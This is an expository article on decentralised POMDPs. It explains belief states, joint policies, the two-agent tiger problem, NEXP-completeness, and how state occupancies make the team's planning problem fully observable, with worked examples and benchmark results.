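# Occupancy states in decentralised planning: how a team's planning problem becomes fully observable

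## Planning for a team whose members act on private information

Decentralised planning means deciding in advance how each member of a team should act when the members will see different things and cannot share what they see. *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs* (Oliehoek and Amato, 2016) gives the example of two robots that clear rubbish from an office. A large bin there takes both robots to carry. The robot beside it finds it full, while the other finds a small bin empty. Neither knows what the other has found, and constant radio contact would overload the office network. Sensors that jointly track an intruder face a similar problem, as do two transmitters whose messages collide when both send at once.

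The decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, is the standard model for a team whose agents share one reward but each see only their own observations. The occupancy state is a probability distribution over world states and everything the agents may have experienced. It makes the team's planning problem fully observable to the planner. Both ideas grew out of models for a single agent.

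### One agent

A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent acting step by step in a world whose state it can see. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent therefore gains nothing by remembering how it reached the current state, and a policy need only map each state, at each step, to an action.

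If the task runs for a fixed number of steps T, called the horizon, a planner can find the best policy by working backwards. Write Vₜ(s) for the largest total reward the agent can expect from step t onward when it starts in state s. After the last step this value is zero. For every earlier step Bellman's equation holds:

Vₜ(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · Vₜ₊₁(s′) ]

Here r is the reward, p is the transition probability, and the sum runs over all next states s′. The action that attains the maximum is the best one to take in state s at step t.

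A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) hides the state. After each action the agent receives an observation, whose probability depends on the action and on the state that results. A single observation may mean little, so the agent's whole past now bears on what it should do. The usual remedy is the belief state, the probability distribution over world states given one particular history of actions and observations. After action a and observation z, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one:

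b′(s′) ∝ o(z | a, s′) · Σ p(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The factor o is the observation probability, the sum runs over the old states s, and the agent rescales the results to add up to one. Take an agent that listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and hears correctly 85% of the time. It starts at even odds. One growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is on the left to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. If the second growl comes from the right instead, the probability returns to 0.5. The belief state omits the order of the growls and everything else in the history that has no bearing on the future. Since the agent can always compute its belief state, a POMDP is an MDP whose states are belief states. An agent in a team cannot run this update, because it requires everybody's actions and observations.

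### The team model

Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, define a Dec-POMDP as a tuple (I, S, A, Z, p, o, r, b₀, T):

- I is the finite set of agents. Write n for their number.
- S is the finite set of world states.
- A is the set of joint actions. A joint action contains one action for each agent i, drawn from that agent's own set Aⁱ.
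- Z is the set of joint observations, which likewise contain one observation for each agent, drawn from its own set Zⁱ.
- p is the transition model, the probability of each next state given the current state and the joint action.
- o is the observation model, the probability of each joint observation given the joint action and the state it led to.
- r is the reward for taking a joint action in a state. There is one number for the whole team.
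- b₀ is the probability distribution over states at the start.
- T is the horizon.

At each step, every agent picks an action. The joint action earns the team a reward and moves the world to a new state. Each agent then receives its own component of the joint observation, but doesn't see the other agents' components or actions. With a single agent, the model is an ordinary POMDP. If each agent had its own reward function, the model would be a partially observable stochastic game, and "the best joint policy" would no longer have a clear meaning.

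In this model, the agents do not observe rewards as they earn them, because a reward can reveal the state. A modeller who wants the agents to see the rewards must include them in the observations. The model also has no separate channel for messages, but agents can still communicate through the world state. In Oliehoek and Amato's example, one agent has an action that marks a blackboard and another agent can observe the mark.

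### Histories, decision rules and policies

An agent has only its own past to go on. The private history of agent i at step t is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received:

θⁱₜ = (aⁱ₀, zⁱ₁, aⁱ₁, …, aⁱₜ₋₁, zⁱₜ)

Each agent's private history is empty at step 0. The joint history θₜ is the tuple of all the agents' private histories at step t. A decentralised decision rule dₜ consists of one map per agent, from that agent's private history to one of its actions. (Dibangoye and colleagues call dₜ a separable joint decision rule.) A joint policy is a sequence of decentralised decision rules, one for each step from 0 to T − 1, and its value is the expected sum of rewards over those steps. Solving a Dec-POMDP means finding a joint policy with the highest value.

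Having one map per agent restricts what the team can do. A central controller that saw the joint history could choose a separate joint action for each history, but a decentralised decision rule must give agent 1 the same action in any two joint histories that differ only in what agent 2 has experienced, because agent 1 cannot tell them apart.

The agents gain nothing by acting at random. If the other agents' policies are fixed, the value of one agent's randomised policy is a weighted average of the values of deterministic policies, so at least one of those does as well as the average. Replacing the agents' policies one at a time in this way gives a deterministic joint policy at least as good as the original. An agent that knows its own deterministic policy can also reconstruct its past actions from its past observations, so the policy only needs to map observation sequences to actions. Such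 a policy is a tree with an action at each node and a branch for each observation.

Most of the literature assumes centralised planning for decentralised execution. Before the task begins, one planner with the full model computes every agent's policy and gives each agent its own. Each agent then follows its policy alone, without communicating. In *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003), Nair, Tambe and colleagues explain that at run time the agents know one another's policies but not one another's observations or actions. The planner knows every policy too, but it sees no observations because it plans before anything has happened. The Dec-POMDP itself does not require a central planner, but the assumption is a mild one because the agents share one goal. Multi-agent reinforcement learning, where agents improve by trial and error, often separates preparation from execution in the same way, and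 *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) also formulates the cooperative learning problem as a Dec-POMDP.

### The two-agent tiger problem

Nair and colleagues adapted a familiar single-agent puzzle, and their version became a common test problem. Two agents face two closed doors. A tiger is behind one and treasure is behind the other, with both arrangements equally likely. At every step, each agent listens, opens the left door or opens the right door. If both listen, the tiger stays where it is, and each agent independently hears it on the correct side with probability 0.85. If either agent opens a door, the problem resets. The tiger is placed behind a random door, and each agent's next observation is equally likely to indicate either side. An agent that was listening cannot tell that its partner opened a door, so it may go on trusting growls from before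 the reset.

The reward depends on what the two do together:

| | Other agent listens | Other agent opens the good door | Other agent opens the tiger's door |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent listens** | −2 | +9 | −101 |
| **Agent opens the good door** | +9 | +20 | −100 |
| **Agent opens the tiger's door** | −101 | −100 | −50 |

The penalty is half as large when both agents open the tiger's door as when they open different doors, so each agent must consider what its partner has probably heard as well as where the tiger is.

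A horizon of two steps is enough to show the effect. Suppose both agents listen, for a reward of −2, and each then opens the door opposite the growl it heard. Both heard correctly with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and they gain 20. Both misheard with probability 0.0225, and they lose 50. With the remaining probability, 0.255, they open different doors and lose 100. The second step is therefore worth −12.175 on average, much worse than the −2 for listening again. The best joint policy at this horizon is to listen twice, for a total of −4. If the agents could compare what they heard, they would open a door when they agreed and listen again when they disagreed. The second step would then be worth 0.7225 × 20 − 0.0225 × 50 − 0.255 × 2 = 12.815, and the whole task 10.815. The task and the agents' hearing accuracy are the same in both cases, so the gap of almost 15 points comes entirely from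 their inability to communicate.

A third step makes opening a door worthwhile. In the optimal joint policy that Oliehoek and Amato draw for horizon 3, each agent listens twice, then opens a door if it heard the tiger on the same side both times and listens again otherwise. Under the reward table, this policy has a value of about 5.19.

### How many joint policies there are

A planner could in principle list every deterministic joint policy, compute the value of each and keep the best. With |Zⁱ| possible observations per agent, a policy tree needs one action for the empty history, |Zⁱ| actions for the next step, |Zⁱ|² for the one after, and so on up to step T − 1. That makes (|Zⁱ|^T − 1)/(|Zⁱ| − 1) choices, each among |Aⁱ| actions. For n agents with sets of the same size, the number of joint policies is

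|Aⁱ|^( n · (|Zⁱ|^T − 1) / (|Zⁱ| − 1) )

In the tiger problem, with two agents, three actions and two observations, there are 3^(2(2^T − 1)) joint policies at horizon T. At horizon 2, each agent's policy specifies three choices, giving 3⁶ = 729 joint policies. At horizon 3, each specifies seven, giving 3¹⁴ = 4,782,969. Horizon 4 gives about 2.06 × 10¹⁴ and horizon 5 about 3.8 × 10²⁹. Evaluating all the joint policies for horizon 5 at a billion a second would take about twelve trillion years. The growth is doubly exponential because the horizon appears in an exponent inside an exponent. Larger observation sets make it steeper. In a box-pushing benchmark with four actions and five observations per agent, Oliehoek and Amato count about 1.7 × 10⁷ joint policies at horizon 2 and 7 × 10¹⁸⁷ at horizon 4.

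The number of joint policies grows only exponentially with the number of agents, and symmetry can reduce that growth. *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs* (Karabulut and Braun, 2026) considers interchangeable agents, for which only the number following each policy matters. With two actions, two observations and two steps, each agent has 8 policies. Twelve agents then have 8¹², or about 69 billion, joint policies, but there are only 50,388 ways to divide twelve interchangeable agents among eight policies. The number of policies per agent still grows doubly exponentially with the horizon.

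### NEXP-completeness

In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved in 2002 that finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs with two or more agents are NEXP-complete when the horizon is smaller than the number of states. The theorem applies to the yes-or-no problem of deciding whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least a given number K. A proof was needed because a large number of candidate policies does not by itself make a problem hard, since a clever method might skip nearly all of them.

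NEXP, nondeterministic exponential time, is the class of questions that an imaginary machine could settle in time exponential in the size of the input if it always guessed right when it faced a choice. Calling the Dec-POMDP question NEXP-complete means that it belongs to this class. This is easy to show, because the machine can guess a joint policy and compute its expected reward, and writing down the policy and computing the reward each take exponential time. It also means that every question in NEXP can be translated efficiently into a question about some Dec-POMDP, so a fast method for Dec-POMDPs would give a fast method for every question in the class.

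Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman had given a simpler proof of this second half in a 2000 conference paper with the same title. They start from a tiling puzzle known to be NEXP-complete. The puzzle is to decide whether an n × n grid can be filled using given types of square tile, under rules about which may sit side by side or one above the other. The input states n in binary, so a short input can describe an enormous grid. In their Dec-POMDP, the environment picks two grid positions at random, bit by bit, and reveals one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile for its position. The reward is 0 if the two answers could belong to one legal tiling and −1 otherwise. For instance, the agents must name the same tile if they received the same position, and compatible tiles if they received neighbouring ones. An expected reward of 0 is possible exactly when a legal tiling of the whole grid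 exists.

The argument depends on each agent's position being private. If the agents could compare positions, they could pick a compatible pair of tiles for each query, and their success would not show that the whole grid can be tiled. Because neither knows which position the other received, both must answer from the same complete tiling, fixed in advance.

It follows that no algorithm can solve every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP in polynomial time. This holds unconditionally, because P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, is known to be smaller than NEXP. Complexity theorists believe that NEXP is also larger than EXP, its counterpart for deterministic machines. If so, the worst cases take more than exponential time; the known exact methods need doubly exponential time for them. Finding a joint policy within a fixed margin of the best is also NEXP-complete, according to a 2003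 result by Rabinovich and colleagues that Oliehoek and Amato cite. These results concern worst cases, so some methods may still solve particular problems at horizons where enumeration would be infeasible.

The corresponding question is easier for single-agent models. It is P-complete for MDPs and PSPACE-complete for POMDPs, so a polynomial amount of memory suffices for POMDPs. Noisy observation alone does not explain the jump from PSPACE to NEXP. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues proved their result even for problems in which the agents' combined observations always reveal the exact state, so a team that could share them would face a plain MDP. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) attributes the jump to the lack of a common belief state, since a channel that made every observation public would turn the Dec-POMDP back into a centralised problem.

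## Why belief states do not carry over from one agent to a team

A single agent can compute its belief state while acting, and that belief state contains everything from its history that it needs to choose the best action. For a team, no distribution over world states has both properties.

### What the belief state does for one agent

An agent needs only the model, its latest action and its latest observation to update its belief state b, so it can discard the history after each update.

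Working backwards from the last step shows that discarding the history costs nothing. At the last step, the expected reward of an action is Σ b(s) · r(s, a), which depends on the history only through b. Now suppose that the best achievable value from step t + 1 onward depends only on the belief at that step. Then at step t

Vₜ(b) = max over a of [ Σ b(s) · r(s, a) + Σ P(z | b, a) · Vₜ₊₁(b′) ]

where the first sum runs over states and the second over observations. P(z | b, a) is the probability that the agent receives z after taking a, and b′ is its updated belief. Everything on the right depends on b alone, so two histories that lead to the same belief have the same value and the same best action. The agent's past policy drops out too. What the agent would have done after other observations has no bearing on what it should do now. With one agent this is easy to overlook, but a team loses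 it.

### A controller that hears everything

The same update works for a team if a is the joint action and z the joint observation. It gives the joint belief, which is the probability of each world state given one joint history. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011), in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs*, point out that the agents cannot compute the joint belief during execution because they cannot see one another's observations. According to Dibangoye and colleagues, a team could act on joint beliefs only if a coordinator gathered every agent's observation and sent back every agent's action at each step, without delay or penalty.

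The tiger problem at horizon 2 shows what such a coordinator gains. Both agents listen first, for −2. Their two growls in one step carry as much information as two successive growls carry for a single agent. The controller then acts as follows:

| | Agent 2 hears left | Agent 2 hears right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 hears left** | Tiger on the left with probability 0.97: both open the right door | Even odds: both listen |
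| **Agent 1 hears right** | Even odds: both listen | Tiger on the right with probability 0.97: both open the left door |

The growls agree with probability 0.745. When they disagree, listening gives a reward of −2, while opening the same door together would give −15 on average. This plan is worth 10.8 in total, compared with −4 for the best pair of independent policies.

No pair of private rules reproduces this table. When agent 1 hears a growl from the left, the controller has it open the right door if agent 2 also heard left and listen if agent 2 heard right. Agent 1's own rule must prescribe one action for both cases, and agent 2 has the same problem with the columns. The difficulty is that the controller acts on a joint belief of either 0.97 or 0.5 and the agent cannot tell which applies, not that the agent is badly informed about the tiger. Its own belief is 0.85, the weighted average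 of the two joint beliefs (0.745 × 0.97 + 0.255 × 0.5).

### Upper bounds from better-informed controllers

The controller's advantage in the tiger problem is an instance of a general inequality. Write Q(z, a) for the expected reward of joint action a at the second step after joint observation z. The controller and the team obtain, respectively,

Σ P(z) · max over a of Q(z, a)

max over d of Σ P(z) · Q(z, d(z))

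The controller chooses the best joint action separately for each joint observation, whereas the team must choose one decentralised decision rule d for all of them. Since the controller could copy the team's rule, it never does worse. The same argument applies to whole policies. A controller with access to the joint history can carry out any joint policy the agents could, so the value of the POMDP with a central controller is an upper bound on the value of the Dec-POMDP. A controller that sees the world state does not need the observations and does at least as well as one that sees only the joint history, so the MDP value is a looser upper bound.

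Oliehoek and colleagues prove that the optimal value of a Dec-POMDP is never higher than that of the corresponding POMDP. They consider agents that share their observations after a delay of k steps. With no delay, the team's problem is a POMDP, and with a delay as long as the horizon, it is a Dec-POMDP. They show by induction that lengthening the delay by one step never raises the optimal value. The value for a one-step delay therefore lies between the Dec-POMDP and POMDP values, which makes it a third upper bound on the Dec-POMDP value.

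In the tiger problem at horizon 2, a one-step delay means the agents share their observations too late to use them, so the bound from delayed sharing equals the true value, −4. The POMDP bound is 10.8. The MDP bound is 18 if the controller chooses its first joint action without seeing the state and sees the state from then on, because it receives −2 for listening and then 20.

Planners use these bounds to abandon partial policies that cannot beat the best complete policy found so far, and a tighter bound lets them abandon more. On the horizon-4 tiger problem, Oliehoek and colleagues needed about five days to find an optimal joint policy with the MDP bound, 99 minutes with the POMDP bound and 53 minutes with the one-step-delay bound.

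A bound can still be a poor guide to action. The MDP value is calculated as if the state were about to become visible, so it undervalues listening. When the same researchers built a horizon-4 policy in a single forward pass, choosing at each step the rule that scored best under the MDP values, they got a policy worth 3.19, while the optimum is 4.80. The POMDP values led to the optimal policy there, but they assign no value to an action whose only benefit is to tell one agent what another has observed, because they are calculated for a central controller that would already know it.

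### An agent's own belief about the world

If the joint belief is out of reach, each agent might at least act on its own belief about the world state. Suppose agent 1 has heard one growl from the left, so that its belief is 0.85, and one step remains. The expected reward of each of its actions depends on what agent 2 does:

| | Agent 2 listens | Agent 2 opens the left door | Agent 2 opens the right door |
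|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 listens** | −2 | −84.5 | −7.5 |
| **Agent 1 opens the left door** | −84.5 | −39.5 | −100 |
| **Agent 1 opens the right door** | −7.5 | −100 | 9.5 |

Agent 1's best action is always to match its partner. If agent 2 opens the left door, agent 1 should open it too, despite being 85% sure that the tiger is there, because facing the tiger together carries a smaller penalty than the alternatives. Each of the three actions can therefore be best at the same belief about the tiger, depending on what agent 2 does.

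Even the figure of 0.85 is correct only if agent 2 listened at the first step. If agent 2 opened a door instead, the problem reset, so the growl carries no information and the belief should be 0.5. Agent 1 therefore needs agent 2's policy both to interpret what it has heard and to predict what will happen next.

### Beliefs that include the teammates

This is easy to repair when the teammates' policies are fixed. Oliehoek and colleagues describe how one agent then faces a POMDP whose hidden state consists of the world state and the other agents' observation histories. The fixed policies determine the teammates' actions from those histories, so this larger state is Markovian, and the agent can plan using a belief over it as in an ordinary POMDP. Nair and colleagues use this idea in a planning method that computes the best policy for one agent while holding the others fixed, then moves on to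 the next agent. It stops when no agent can improve the joint policy by changing only its own policy.

Stopping there does not guarantee a good joint policy. Suppose both tiger agents plan to listen once and then open the left door whatever they hear. Listening earns −2 and opening the door earns −15 on average, for a total of −17. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own policy, since the table above shows that an agent should open the left door if its partner will. An agent that hears a growl from the right has even more reason to do so. The method would therefore stop at −17, although the agents could earn −4 by changing their policies together.

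A planner looking for the best joint policy cannot treat any agent's policy as fixed. It needs agent 1's belief to choose agent 1's policy, but that belief depends on agent 2's policy, and the best policy for agent 2 depends on agent 1's. This circularity remains even when the agents model one another explicitly, as in the interactive POMDP. In that framework, each agent's model of its partner contains the partner's model of the agent, which Oliehoek and colleagues note leads to an infinite recursion of beliefs.

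*Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein, 2004) presents a way to plan with such beliefs without choosing a particular one. The method builds policy trees from the last step backwards and keeps a set of candidate trees for each agent. An agent's multi-agent belief is a probability distribution over pairs of a world state and the candidate trees its teammates might follow from that step on. Because the right belief is unknown during planning, the method deletes a tree only if other candidates do at least as well at every belief. Deleting one agent's tree removes a possibility from the others' beliefs, which may allow further deletions, so the method repeats the test for each agent in turn until it can delete no more trees. For a team with a shared reward, at least one optimal joint policy survives.

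This avoids the circle, but the beliefs quickly become large. In the tiger problem with one step to go, each agent has three candidate trees, one per action, so a multi-agent belief assigns probabilities to six pairs of a state and the other agent's tree, instead of to two states. None of the three trees can be pruned, because each is best at some belief, as the table of matching actions shows. With two steps to go, each agent has 27 candidates before pruning, and a belief has 54 entries. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in a symposium version of the paper, tried the method on two nodes that share a broadcast channel, where neither message gets through if both send at once. Enumeration without pruning ran out of memory after horizon 3. Pruning let them go only one step further, to horizon 4, although it kept just about 1% of the policies that enumeration would have produced there.

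### How earlier decisions change which later ones are best

In an MDP, the planner can work backwards because the best decisions at step t depend on what will happen later and not on how the agent behaved before. Oliehoek, in *Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs* (2013), explains why this does not hold for a team. The main obstacle is that the agents have no sufficient statistic while acting. No summary can replace their observation histories without loss, so they must act on the histories themselves. As a result, how the team should act after a given joint history can depend on its earlier decisions, even when different earlier decisions could have led to the same history.

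At the last step of the tiger problem with horizon 3, both agents have listened twice. Agent 1 heard a growl on the left both times, and agent 2 heard one on the right and then one on the left. Three of the four growls were heard on the left, so the joint belief that the tiger is there is 0.97. If the plan was for both agents to listen twice whatever they heard, the best rule for the last step is that each agent opens the opposite door after two matching growls and listens otherwise. Agent 1 therefore opens the right door, agent 2 listens, and the expected reward after this joint history is about 5.7.

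In a variant of the earlier plan with one detail changed, agent 2 opens the right door at the second step if its first growl came from the left, and listens again if it came from the right. In this joint history its first growl came from the right, so it listened, and the joint history and the joint belief are exactly as before. But agent 1 doesn't know what agent 2 heard. To agent 1, there is a 74.5% chance that agent 2 also heard left at first, opened the door and reset the problem, which would make agent 1's second growl uninformative. After two growls from the left, agent 1's belief that the tiger is on the left is now only 0.59, and opening the right door while agent 2 listens is worth about −36. The best rule for the last step therefore has agent 1 listen, and the expected reward after this joint history falls to −2. The best action changed because of what agent 2 would have done if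 its first growl had come from the left.

A central controller picks the best joint action for each joint history separately, so the probabilities of the other joint histories do not matter to it. A team member sees only its private history, so it must choose one action for all the joint histories that contain that private history. The best action depends on how likely each of those joint histories is, which in turn depends on the past policy. The joint belief therefore does not determine the value of a joint history. Oliehoek and colleagues plotted optimal values for the horizon-4 tiger problem and found joint histories with the same joint belief but different values.

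One remedy is to make the past joint policy an explicit argument of the value function. Bellman's equation then works again, but the planner must solve it for every past joint policy. The horizon-3 tiger problem has 729 past joint policies at its last step, and the number grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. Oliehoek observes that even if choosing the best decision rule were easy, this method could handle a horizon at most one step longer than brute force can.

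However, the past policy matters only through the probabilities it produces, and different policies can produce the same probabilities. Oliehoek counted the distributions over world states and joint observation histories that deterministic past policies produce. In the tiger problem, the 729 two-step policies produce only 20 different distributions. A firefighting benchmark also has 729 policies, but each produces a different distribution.

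## Independent agents: when a distribution over world states is enough

Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec (2012), in *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search*, studied teams whose agents can neither affect nor observe one another. They argued that, to choose the next decentralised decision rule for such a team, the planner needs only the distribution over world states that the past joint policy produces, without any histories. The occupancy-state approach began with this case.

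### Agents that interact only through the reward

A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP in which the agents' combined observations reveal the world state. In a transition-independent Dec-MDP, the world state s is a tuple of local states, one per agent. Agent i sees its own local state sⁱ exactly and sees nothing else. Its next local state depends only on its current one and its own action:

p(s′ | s, a) = p¹(s′¹ | s¹, a¹) · … · pⁿ(s′ⁿ | sⁿ, aⁿ)

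The reward r(s, a) can still depend on all the local states and actions at once. If it were a sum of separate rewards, one per agent, the problem would split into n ordinary MDPs.

In a standard test problem, two robots on a grid try to meet. Each knows its own cell but cannot see the other robot, and its moves sometimes fail. *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) describes three Mars rovers that explore neighbouring areas without radio contact. Two rovers can visit a site on their shared border without getting in each other's way, but the value of the data depends on whether one or both visit. At one site, one visit is worth 5 and two visits are worth 15. At another, one visit is worth 9 and a second adds nothing.

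The conditions are strict enough to exclude a rover that could leave a mark on a rock for another to find, or two rovers that could push the same obstacle from opposite sides. *Scalable Planning in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2021) defines a looser condition, under which the other agents' influence on an agent's transition probabilities is at most δ. But any influence can let an agent learn about its partners from its own movements, and the proof below depends on the agent learning nothing about them this way.

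### Why an agent can forget its history

Suppose there are two agents, and let them follow any joint policy, even one that uses their full private histories. Each history begins with the agent's starting local state. Write η₀ for the distribution over starting states. The probability of a pair of private histories is then

P(θ¹, θ²) = η₀(s¹₀, s²₀) · F¹(θ¹) · F²(θ²)

F¹ is the product of the probabilities of agent 1's own transitions, or zero if its policy would not have chosen the actions in θ¹. F² is the same for agent 2. If the starting positions are independent, η₀ also splits into one factor per agent. The two histories are then independent, so

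P(θ² | θ¹) = P(θ²)

Agent 1 can infer nothing about agent 2's history from its own. In the tiger problem, by contrast, both agents hear the same tiger, so what one hears is evidence of what the other has heard.

At the last step, agent 1 should choose the action a¹ that maximises

Σ P(θ²) · r((s¹, s²), a¹, d²(θ²))

where the sum runs over agent 2's private histories, s² is the local state at the end of θ², and d² is agent 2's decision rule. Agent 1's own history enters only through its current local state s¹. One step earlier, agent 1 must also consider where its action will take it, but p¹ determines that from s¹ and a¹, and the value of the next local state does not depend on the history either. The argument repeats back to the first step. With agent 2's policy fixed, agent 1 therefore faces an ordinary MDP over its own local states, with rewards that may change from step to step.

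Agent 1 can therefore switch, without loss, to a Markov policy, which chooses an action from only the current local state and the step number. Agent 2 can then do the same, so some joint Markov policy is optimal. Goldman and Zilberstein had proved in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2004) that an agent can use a Markov policy without loss if its teammates do. The 2012 proof holds whatever policies the teammates use, so two agents with memories cannot do better together than the best pair without.

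An agent still needs the step number to choose its action, because a rover at a given site may have time for another experiment at noon but not in the evening. It also matters that the agent observes its local state exactly. Goldman and Zilberstein conjecture that an agent needs its whole observation sequence if the agents' combined observations do not reveal the world state, even when transitions and observations are independent.

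### Correlated starting positions

The proof assumed that the agents' starting positions are independent. A known starting state also works, because the positions are then fixed and so independent. Goldman and Zilberstein assume a single known starting state, as do Becker and colleagues. Dibangoye and colleagues allow any distribution η₀ and state the equality P(θ² | θ¹) = P(θ²), but omit the proof for lack of space. If the starting positions are correlated, both the equality and the theorem can fail.

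Suppose a coin toss places two robots together in either a left-hand or a right-hand cell. At the first step, robot 1 moves to a hub between the cells whatever action it takes, and robot 2 stays where it is. At the second step, robot 1 names a side, and the team earns a reward of 1 if robot 2 is there. Each robot always sees its own position, and neither affects the other's movements, so this is a transition-independent Dec-MDP. If robot 1 remembers where it started, the team always earns the reward. A Markov policy must name the same side every time robot 1 is at the hub, so the team earns 0.5 on average.

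If the robots' starting cells were independent, memory would be useless and the best possible value would be 0.5. Yet the distribution over world states at the second step is the same in both versions, with robot 1 at the hub and robot 2 equally likely to be in either cell. So when the starts are correlated, this distribution does not determine the value of the best decision.

In the formula for P(θ¹, θ²), η₀ is the only link between the two histories, so agent 1's history is informative about agent 2 only through agent 1's starting position. Adding that position to the local state restores the result but enlarges the state space.

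### The state occupancy

Once the agents use Markov policies, a decentralised decision rule d assigns an action to each agent's local state, and therefore a joint action d(s) to each world state. The planner can compute how likely each world state is at each step from the start distribution and the rules chosen so far. This distribution is the state occupancy η. After the team applies rule d, it becomes

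η′(s′) = Σ p(s′ | s, d(s)) · η(s)

where the sum runs over the old states s. The update involves no observation and no chance, so the planner knows every future state occupancy as soon as it has chosen the rules. The expected reward at a step is Σ η(s) · r(s, d(s)), which also depends only on η and d. Bellman's equation then applies to state occupancies:

Vₜ(η) = max over d of [ Σ η(s) · r(s, d(s)) + Vₜ₊₁(η′) ]

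This holds for Markov policies whatever the start distribution. If the agents' starting states are correlated, the equation still gives the best Markov policy, but a policy with memory may do better.

A belief state is conditional on what has happened, whereas the state occupancy is conditional only on the plan. By the law of total probability,

ηₜ(s) = Σ P(θₜ) · P(s | θₜ)

where the sum runs over joint histories. The state occupancy is thus the average of all the belief states the team might hold, each weighted by its probability.

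Take two robots that start independently, each equally likely to be in the left or the right cell. At each step, a robot can stay or try to move to the other cell, and a move succeeds with probability 0.9. The team wants the robots in the same cell. All four world states start with probability 0.25. Under the rule "everyone go left", a robot already on the left stays there and a robot on the right tries to move. The new probability that both are on the left is

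0.25 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 0.9025

The four terms correspond to the four starting states. The full update is:

| | Both left | Robot 1 left, robot 2 right | Robot 1 right, robot 2 left | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before** | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| **After "everyone go left"** | 0.9025 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.0025 |

The robots end up together with probability 0.905, compared with 0.5 if both stay. None of the 16 possible rules does better. A controller that could see both robots would move only one when they were apart, which would raise the overall probability to 0.95.

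The beliefs average out as the formula requires. After the move, robot 1 sees its own cell and believes that robot 2 is on the left with probability 0.95. Robot 1 is on the left with probability 0.95, so both are on the left with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, as in the table.

Outside this class, a distribution over world states is not enough even for policies without memory. Agents act on their observations, and when these are noisy, the same state can produce different ones. *On Markov Policies For Decentralized POMDPs* (Dibangoye, 2018) therefore uses a distribution over pairs of a world state and a current joint observation. Planning with this distribution finds the best policy among those that react only to the latest observation. That restriction can be severe. In the tiger problem, for example, the optimal horizon-3 policy depends on both growls an agent has heard. In general,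 the planner needs a distribution that includes joint histories.

### From NEXP to NP

Independence greatly reduces the worst-case difficulty of planning. A Markov policy needs one action for each local state at each step, or |Sⁱ| · T choices per agent. On a 3 × 3 grid with horizon 5, that is 45 choices, while a policy tree for the same horizon with nine possible observations has 7,381 nodes.

Deciding whether some joint policy has a value of at least K is therefore in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. The proof is a joint Markov policy, which a computer can check by updating the state occupancy T times and adding up the expected rewards. In a general Dec-MDP, the policy can be exponentially large, and the problem is NEXP-complete.

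Solving a transition-independent Dec-MDP is still NP-complete. Becker and colleagues show this with a one-shot team problem that was already known to be NP-complete. Two agents each see a random number and choose an action, and the cost depends on both numbers and both actions. This problem can be written as a transition-independent Dec-MDP whose first step draws the numbers. It is hard because the agents must coordinate many separate choices, and forgetting the past does not help with that. A simple enough reward removes this difficulty. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that the problem is P-complete when the team has a single goal state and all actions cost the same, because each agent can then take its own quickest route.

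### Markov policy search

Earlier exact methods for this class searched through policies. The coverage set algorithm of Becker and colleagues uses the fact that agent 2's policy matters to agent 1 only through the probabilities of certain events, such as agent 2 collecting data at a shared site. It finds every policy of agent 1 that is optimal for some combination of these probabilities, computes agent 2's best response to each, and keeps the best pair. Storing these candidates takes a lot of time and memory.

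Markov policy search, the 2012 algorithm, searches through state occupancies instead. It adapts learning real-time A*, a method for deterministic problems that updates only the states it visits. The algorithm keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value. The first upper bound is the MDP value, and the first lower bound is the value of any Markov policy, such as a random one. Each trial starts from η₀ and proceeds as follows:

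1. At the current state occupancy, choose the rule with the highest sum of immediate reward and upper bound at the next state occupancy.
2. Replace the current upper bound with that sum.
3. Move to the next state occupancy and repeat until the horizon.
4. Compute the value of the policy formed by the chosen rules. If it exceeds the lower bound, keep the policy and raise the bound.

The trials end when the two bounds at η₀ differ by at most ε, a margin set in advance. The upper bound is never below the value of the best Markov policy, so the value of the policy kept is then within ε of the best.

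Choosing a rule takes the most computation. On the 3 × 3 grid, each robot has nine local states and five actions, which gives 5¹⁸, or about 3.8 × 10¹², decentralised decision rules at every step. One version of the algorithm lists them all, so it works only on small problems. The other uses constraint optimisation to find the best rule without listing every one.

Dibangoye and colleagues compared the constraint version with GMAA*-ICE, a heuristic search for general Dec-POMDPs, and with bilinear programming, an earlier method for two-agent problems in this class. Their results for five two-agent benchmarks include:

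| Problem | World states | Markov policy search: time for horizon 100 | GMAA*-ICE: longest horizon solved | Bilinear programming: longest horizon solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recycling robots | 4 | 0.4 s | 70 | 50 |
| Meeting, 3 × 3 grid | 81 | 13 s | 5 | 10 |
| Meeting, 8 × 8 grid | 4,096 | 215 s | 5 | none |
| Navigation (MIT) | 7,225 | 1,236 s | 10 | none |
| Navigation (ISR) | 8,100 | 1,294 s | 3 | 2 |

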